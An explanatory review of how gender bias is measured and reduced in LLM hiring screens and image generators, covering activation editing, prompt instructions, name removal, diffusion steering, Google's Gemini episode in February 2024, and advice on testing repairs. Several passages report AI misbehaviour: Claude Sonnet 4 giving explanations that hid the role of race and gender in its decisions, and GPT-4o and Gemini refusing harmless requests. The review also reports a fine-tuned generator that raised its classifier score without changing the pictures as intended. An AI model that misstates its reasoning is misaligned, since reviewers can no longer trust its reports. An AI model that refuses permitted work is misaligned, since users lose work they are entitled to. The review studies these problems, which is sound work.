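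The researchers first showed that instructions not to discriminate can fail when a test becomes more realistic. They gave models about 110 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The models treated women and men almost equally until the researchers added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The resulting gaps mostly favoured women. Removing the page's language about diversity didn't eliminate the gaps in the commercial models.

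To edit a model, Karvonen and Marks averaged its activations for prompts about women and for prompts about men, and used the difference to find a gender direction, u. They then applied this formula at every word and layer:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

The number b is halfway between the two group averages. If women's prompts average 5 along the gender direction and men's average 3, the edit sets every activation to 4 along that direction. Setting this value to zero, as the embedding method does, could produce activations that rarely occur in the model. In early trials, zeroing these directions left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

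The gap in the table is women's interview rate minus men's, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative gap favours men. The last column shows the percentage-point change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple prompt | With company details | With details, after editing | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
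| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

The edit reduced the three larger gaps substantially. The gender direction came from a separate set of invented decisions, so the edit wasn't tuned to the résumés. But the paper's claim that the remaining bias was always below 2.5% is true only of averages over the four instructions. With one instruction, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, the edited model favoured men by 3.2 points.

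With company details in the prompt, the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but before the edit the model had accepted only 55% of women and 59% of Black candidates, the groups it favoured. Raising other candidates to those rates couldn't have produced an overall rate of 67%.

Other edits are meant to change how a model writes. Van Koevering and Field pushed a small Llama model towards a writing style associated with women or with men, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of settings. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) describes changing individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, to produce feminine, masculine or neutral wording. Each edit should change the wording without changing the meaning.

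### Instructions in the prompt

Employers that use a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit its activations, so they often rely on instructions to avoid bias. These are easy to add and can work in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in commercial models despite them. When they added details about Meta, asked for reasoning and told GPT-4o to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, it accepted 6.3% of men and 12.6% of women with one such instruction, an impact ratio of 0.50 for men. With another instruction, which explicitly warned against favouring any group even with good intentions, Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 36% of men and 50% of women.

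The models' explanations didn't reveal their bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to reduce gender bias without access to a model's weights, instructing the model to ignore gender and using software to remove names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted 60 real résumés from a US dataset, half from finance and half from healthcare, to the standard Japanese format (*rirekisho*). Each résumé appeared under 12 women's and 12 men's names, all with the surname Sato. The researchers chose first names whose final sound and written character strongly indicate gender.

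Five models scored every candidate from 1 to 10 for two jobs in the relevant sector, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse. They did this under three conditions (no measure, the instruction and name removal), for a total of 43,200 requests.

Without any bias mitigation, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. The gap favoured women in all four jobs, so it didn't follow the usual pattern of favouring whichever gender is more common in the occupation. It was statistically significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

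The instruction, written in Japanese, told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. With it, the gap was still 0.14 points. In the main statistical analysis, the instruction reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. Even a reduction of 0.068 would remove only about two-fifths of the gap. Llama's preference for women became statistically significant with the instruction.

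Removing names eliminated nearly all of the gap. This was inevitable because the name was the only gender cue, so without it the women's and men's prompts were identical. A real *rirekisho* normally also includes a photograph.

The name filter caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. The other four models gave different scores to identical prompts in 17% of comparisons, even with the temperature set to zero. These differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the average gender gap. Random variation could therefore affect an individual applicant more than gender bias does, although it wouldn't consistently favour women or men.

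The study tested only one wording of the instruction, and its résumés described American careers. But its main result agrees with *Automating inequality?*, in which asking models to be neutral also made almost no difference.

Stronger instructions can overcorrect. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that with one prompt meant to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking a model to check its own answer can also make results worse. In *Self-Debias* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 9.5 points across the paper's tests when prompted to correct itself. The paper proposes training models to correct themselves instead.

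### Checking a repair

A lower bias score on the task used to design a repair isn't enough to show that the repair works. *Self-Debias* training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on BBQ's multiple-choice questions from 91.1% to 97.4%. Among the remaining wrong answers, the share with stereotyped reasoning fell only from 29.2% to 23.1%. Before using such a model for career advice, a developer should also test it with open-ended requests for salary advice and job suggestions.

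Results for each occupation can show whether a repair removed a stereotype or just shifted every score towards women. Suppose a model favours men by 4 points for mechanics and women by 2 points for nurses. A repair that moves every job 4 points towards women would close the gap for mechanics but widen the gap for nurses to 6 points. Karvonen and Marks tested only IT résumés, so their results don't show how their edit would affect scores for mechanics or nurses.

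Checking for overcorrection requires recording the direction of each gap as well as its size. If a repair changes a gap from 3 points in favour of men to 3 points in favour of women, a report that gives only the size will show no change.

Reducing a model's gender bias can also damage unrelated abilities. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias could worsen others and make text less coherent. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), most existing methods reduced bias but significantly lowered scores for language ability. The paper's own method, which trains a model to unlearn stereotypes, changed those scores by 0.2 to 1.42 points. In *BiasFreeBench*, one method that edits a model's weights directly removed more bias than preference training but reduced general ability.

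General tests can miss damage to a particular product. An employer should also check whether the model still ranks stronger candidates above weaker ones, whether its acceptance rate has changed and how often it refuses to answer.

Finally, the model must still use gender where it is relevant. In medicine, a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant, according to the World Health Organization's thresholds. To test the repaired model's difference awareness in medicine, a developer can ask it about this blood result for a woman and a man, then about a sprained ankle, where the advice should normally be the same. The model could fail the few MMLU questions where sex matters with little change in its overall score.

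Activation editing happens while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so a company could switch it on for résumé screening and off for medical questions. With retraining, the company would have to keep a separate copy of the model for each use.

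## Reducing gender bias in image generators

Developers can intervene at several points between a user's prompt and the finished image. Most methods aim to bring the share of women in the images closer to a target. Fewer address how the images portray women and men, or how to handle prompts that need no correction.

### Where a developer can intervene

A diffusion model removes noise over a series of steps, often 20 to 50, guided by embeddings that a text encoder makes from the prompt. At each step, cross-attention layers link those embeddings to regions of the picture, and the model predicts what noise to remove.

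The software usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number s is the guidance scale. If the two predictions for one value are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and s is 7, the software uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. This step also strengthens whatever the model associates with the prompt. According to *DebFilter* (2026), this is one way that bias in the text embeddings grows during generation.

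A developer can rewrite the prompt, alter the predictions, edit the cross-attention layers or retrain part of the model. A company that uses someone else's generator over the internet can usually only rewrite the prompt.

Changing the training pictures is harder and can increase bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the data created or amplified demographic biases. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so this change reduced a bias against generating them.

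### Rewriting the prompt

In 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to generate more diverse pictures of people when a prompt, such as "firefighter", doesn't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* doesn't explain the technique, but a service can produce this effect by adding words such as "woman" to some prompts before the model receives them. After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting percentage, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

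*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested a general instruction on five models. It compared plain prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with versions that also told the model to "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and avoid stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of women with the plain prompt, then with the instruction. Each percentage is based on about ten pictures.

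| Model | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

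The average share of women across the 25 combinations rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split barely changed, from 37 to 36.6 percentage points. The instruction mostly replaced men with women in jobs associated with men and rarely added men to jobs associated with women. With so few pictures, chance could explain a change from 56% to 33%, but not one from 0% to 100%.

The wording of the instruction probably contributed. It specifies diversity "across the batch", but the sample code in the paper requests one picture at a time, so the model has no information about the other nine. If the model treats a woman as the diverse choice for a chief executive, it may generate a woman every time.

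Software outside the model can avoid this problem by deciding how many pictures of each kind to request. In the method from *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026), the user declares a target and the software writes prompts in those proportions. For 100 pictures of doctors and an even split, it would request 50 female doctors and 50 male doctors. A language model can also set the target from workforce statistics, giving its sources and a confidence score. If confidence is low, the system uses a preset target. Nizam and Davis tested the method mainly on skin tone, with gender as a further example. The method's main advantage is that anyone can compare the declared target with the result.

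### Steering each picture

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the model's prediction at each step of generating an image, without changing the prompt. A lookup table lists occupations that need correction. When a prompt contains one, the software randomly chooses whether to push the prediction towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The odds are even by default, but a user can change them, for example to 70/30.

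Friedrich and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 150 occupations, which they grouped by whether they leaned towards women or men. After steering, the median share of women in each group was within four percentage points of 50%, though some occupations still varied widely. The rest of the picture usually changed little.

The method works only for biases that someone has put in the table. It was also unreliable with instructions for non-binary people, and pictures of a "dishwasher" were hard to correct because the word also means a machine. Someone could use the same controls to strengthen a stereotype.

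### Editing the link between words and pictures

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the model itself, but without training it again. Cross-attention layers multiply each word's embedding c by a table of weights, W, to produce the values that shape the picture. The method calculates a new W that minimises

sum over edited words of |Wc − v*|² + sum over protected words of |Wc − W(old)c|²

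For an edited word such as "doctor", v* is the old output plus an adjustment towards "female" or "male". The second sum penalises changes to words that should keep their meaning. The calculation has an exact solution and takes less than a minute.

Editing "doctor" can also affect "teacher", so the developers work in rounds. In each round, they generate sample pictures, measure the gender balance and adjust each job. Once a job is within five points of its target, they move it to the protected list.

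Across 35 jobs, the average distance from an even gender split fell from about 34 percentage points to 11. But the edit covers only listed words, and other words have their own gender associations. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" produced equal numbers of women and men, while "successful person" produced men in 88 of 100 pictures.

### Fine-tuning towards a target share

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) trains an image generator further until its output matches a chosen gender split. Suppose the model makes ten pictures of plumbers, eight of them men, and the target is an even split. A classifier estimates the gender of each face, and the method finds the smallest set of changes that would meet the target, in this case turning about three of the men into women. Training then rewards those changes and penalises unrealistic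 faces and unnecessary differences from the original pictures.

Training on 1,000 occupations reduced the average distance from an even split on 50 others from about 34 points to 12. Unlike a lookup table, the repair extended to jobs that nobody had listed. The target can also be an unequal split. When Shen and colleagues asked for 25% older people, they got 24.8%.

The side effects depended on which part of the model Shen and colleagues trained. Training the part that removes noise sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but that looked to people like the other, so the score improved without the picture changing as intended. They therefore recommend training the text encoder or adding a few learned tokens to the prompt. Correcting for race alone slightly widened the gender gap, raising the average distance from 34 points to 37.

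### How the methods compare

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with its own on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 pictures for each of eight jobs. The last column is an automated score for how well pictures match ordinary captions; higher is better.

| Method | Average distance from an even split | Women among pilots | Men among nurses | Match with captions |
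|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40 points | 15% | 0.7% | 26.4 |
| Fair Diffusion | 17 points | 74% | 16% | 26.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 40 points | 24% | 0.3% | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 26 points | 26% | 21% | 25.6 |
| EquiSteer | 5 points | 42% | 43% | 26.6 |

Fair Diffusion's results show that steering pictures towards men or women with equal probability doesn't guarantee an even split. If the software steers half of the nurse pictures towards men and only 16% of all the nurse pictures show men, steering towards men worked at most about a third of the time. For pilots, the method overcorrected.

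Only 5% of the doctors were women when Unified Concept Editing was used in this test, which contradicts the method's original paper, where Gandikota and colleagues brought doctors to within about 10 points of an even split. Shen and colleagues also found a small effect, from 34 points to 30. The tests differed in their prompts and possibly their settings, and developers may tune their own method more carefully than competitors do. EquiSteer may have had the same advantage here, since its developers ran this comparison.

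EquiSteer resembles the activation editing used on chatbots. For each picture, it picks a gender at random and removes the existing gender signal from the cross-attention outputs. It then adds the signal for the chosen gender, at a strength measured from prompts that name a gender.

Its most useful addition is a gate that stops the software from changing the output when a prompt names a gender, as in "a male nurse". At the first step, the software measures how strongly the outputs point toward either gender, and it makes no change if the result is above a threshold. For example, if prompts that name a gender average 10 on this measure and neutral prompts average 4, the threshold is 7, halfway between them. When the prompt asked for a man, about 73% of pictures showed one without the gate, compared with over 99% with it.

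The gate makes one decision for the whole picture, so it can't treat two people in a scene differently. It may also miss historical context. The prompt "A cardinal in 1800" has no gendered word, so the software might correct it like any other job.

Other recent work makes repairs more flexible. *DebFilter* lets users choose whether to filter gender, age or both while the model runs. *FairGen* (2025) can guide images towards any distribution but does not specify which one is fair. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) addresses the risk that a repair works at one guidance scale but not at another. This matters because users of open models can change that setting.

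### Stereotypes that survive equal numbers

An image generator can produce equal numbers of women and men but still show the men working and the women posing. Rewriting prompts to specify gender, as in "a female engineer", doesn't correct this. Chakraborty and colleagues added a corrective instruction to prompts that already named a gender, but it removed only 14% to 18% of the job-specific differences in posture, activity and objects.

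Their own fix targets the first 10% to 20% of the steps, where about 80% of the difference in layout between a woman's picture and a man's appears. During these steps, the software averages the model's predictions for "a man working as a chef" and "a woman working as a chef", so the layout comes from both prompts. It then switches to the gender the user requested for the later steps, which produce the person.

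The averaging removed 58% to 72% of the job-specific differences on four models. It kept the requested gender in at least 95% of pictures and took about 1.2 times as much computing. Using one gender's prompt for the early steps and then switching worked less well, keeping the requested gender in only 76% to 82% of pictures.

Chakraborty and colleagues report a higher headline figure, a reduction of 79% to 97%, but they use a score in which opposite gaps can cancel out. They point out this problem when they assess Fair Diffusion. On one model, Fair Diffusion had the best score of any practical method, but the gaps were 29% larger in total than before because it had reversed some of them.

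Bias is harder to reduce this way in features that form later in the process. The tendency to draw women younger than men shrank by only 29% to 40%, and differences in expression and clothing shrank by 13% to 28%.

### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a diversity measure involved Gemini, Google's chatbot. In early February 2024, Google added a feature, built on its Imagen 2 model, that could create pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that users soon posted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to show white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it published an explanation the next day.

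Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted it to work for users around the world. Someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people.

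Raghavan described two failures. The tuning that added variety made no exception for prompts where variety was clearly wrong, and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts. Google responded by turning off image generation of people and promised extensive testing before restoring it. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning rewrote prompts or changed the model, so outsiders can't tell which method failed.

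The complaints were mainly about race, but a rule that varies gender without regard to context would make the same mistake. Raghavan's examples separate three kinds of prompt:

- A generic prompt, such as "someone walking a dog", leaves the person open, so the designer has to choose a default.
- A specified prompt, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", already contains the answer.
- A historical or cultural prompt may not mention race or gender, but the setting limits who could plausibly appear.

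Software can recognise many prompts that specify gender from their wording, but historical prompts require knowledge of the world. A historical setting may also call for a mix, since a picture of surgeons in 1950 should show mostly men but could include a woman. A user who asks for a female cardinal in 1800 presumably knows that there were none. A sensible order is to follow explicit requests first, then the historical setting, and to apply the default only when neither determines gender.

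### What the failure says about correction

Some critics saw the pictures as proof that Google should not have corrected its model at all. Eastern Mirror (2024) reports that Elon Musk accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming". Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that others blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while more sympathetic observers saw a good-faith but imperfect attempt to show variety.

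Removing correction altogether would satisfy critics who consider it illegitimate, but it would not make the model accurate. For 56% of the occupations that Friedrich and colleagues examined, Stable Diffusion's pictures were further from an even gender split than its training pictures, and OpenAI's filters unintentionally reduced the number of women. Critics who want accuracy would still have to correct the model, with the workforce share as the target. Those who object mainly to a company imposing its views could instead ask it to publish its default correction and let users turn it off.

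If the mistake was to ignore context, the generator should still show a range of people for generic prompts, but have a check that turns this off when a prompt specifies a setting. This reading explains the historical errors better, since Google says that Gemini should have followed the setting. It doesn't answer the objection to correcting generic prompts, because even if the check always worked, Google would still decide what kind of person appears when a user asks for someone walking a dog.

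The two designs are more alike than the public argument made them seem. Neither would show Black soldiers in the Nazi army unless the user asked for them, and both could let users choose the target.

### Testing a repair

A test should begin with the different kinds of prompt, because a repair that succeeds on one can fail on another.

| Prompt | Examples | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
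| Generic | "An engineer at work" | The share of women is close to the declared target in each job |
| Specified | "A male nurse", "a female engineer" | Nearly every picture shows the person requested |
| Historical | "Cardinals electing a pope in 1800", "nuns in a medieval convent" | The people fit the setting, whether that means all men or all women |
| Specified and historical | "A female cardinal in 1800" | The explicit request takes priority |
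| Several people | "A male nurse talking to a surgeon" | The nurse is a man, and the surgeon's gender follows the default |

Testers should try several wordings of each generic prompt. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the version of Stable Diffusion that was least biased on average also varied most with wording, although chance may explain part of that. For an open model, testers should repeat the test at different guidance scales. They should also measure race and age bias, since reducing one kind of bias can worsen another.

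To check picture quality, testers can generate each picture with and without the repair, starting from the same random noise. People who don't know which version they are seeing then judge how realistic each picture is and how well it fits the prompt. They should also label the gender they perceive, because a repair trained against a classifier may change the classifier's labels without changing what people see. Testers should count refusals separately, or a generator that declines difficult prompts will look better than it is.

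In the last part of the test, testers look for stereotypes in pictures with equal numbers of women and men. They can generate pairs of a woman and a man, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, and compare their activity, tools, gaze and apparent age. They should average the size of the gaps and report the direction separately, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose men hold tools 30 percentage points more often than women among both chefs and mechanics. After the repair, men hold them 20 points more often among chefs and 20 points less often among mechanics. The signed average is now zero, but the average size of the gaps is still 20 points.
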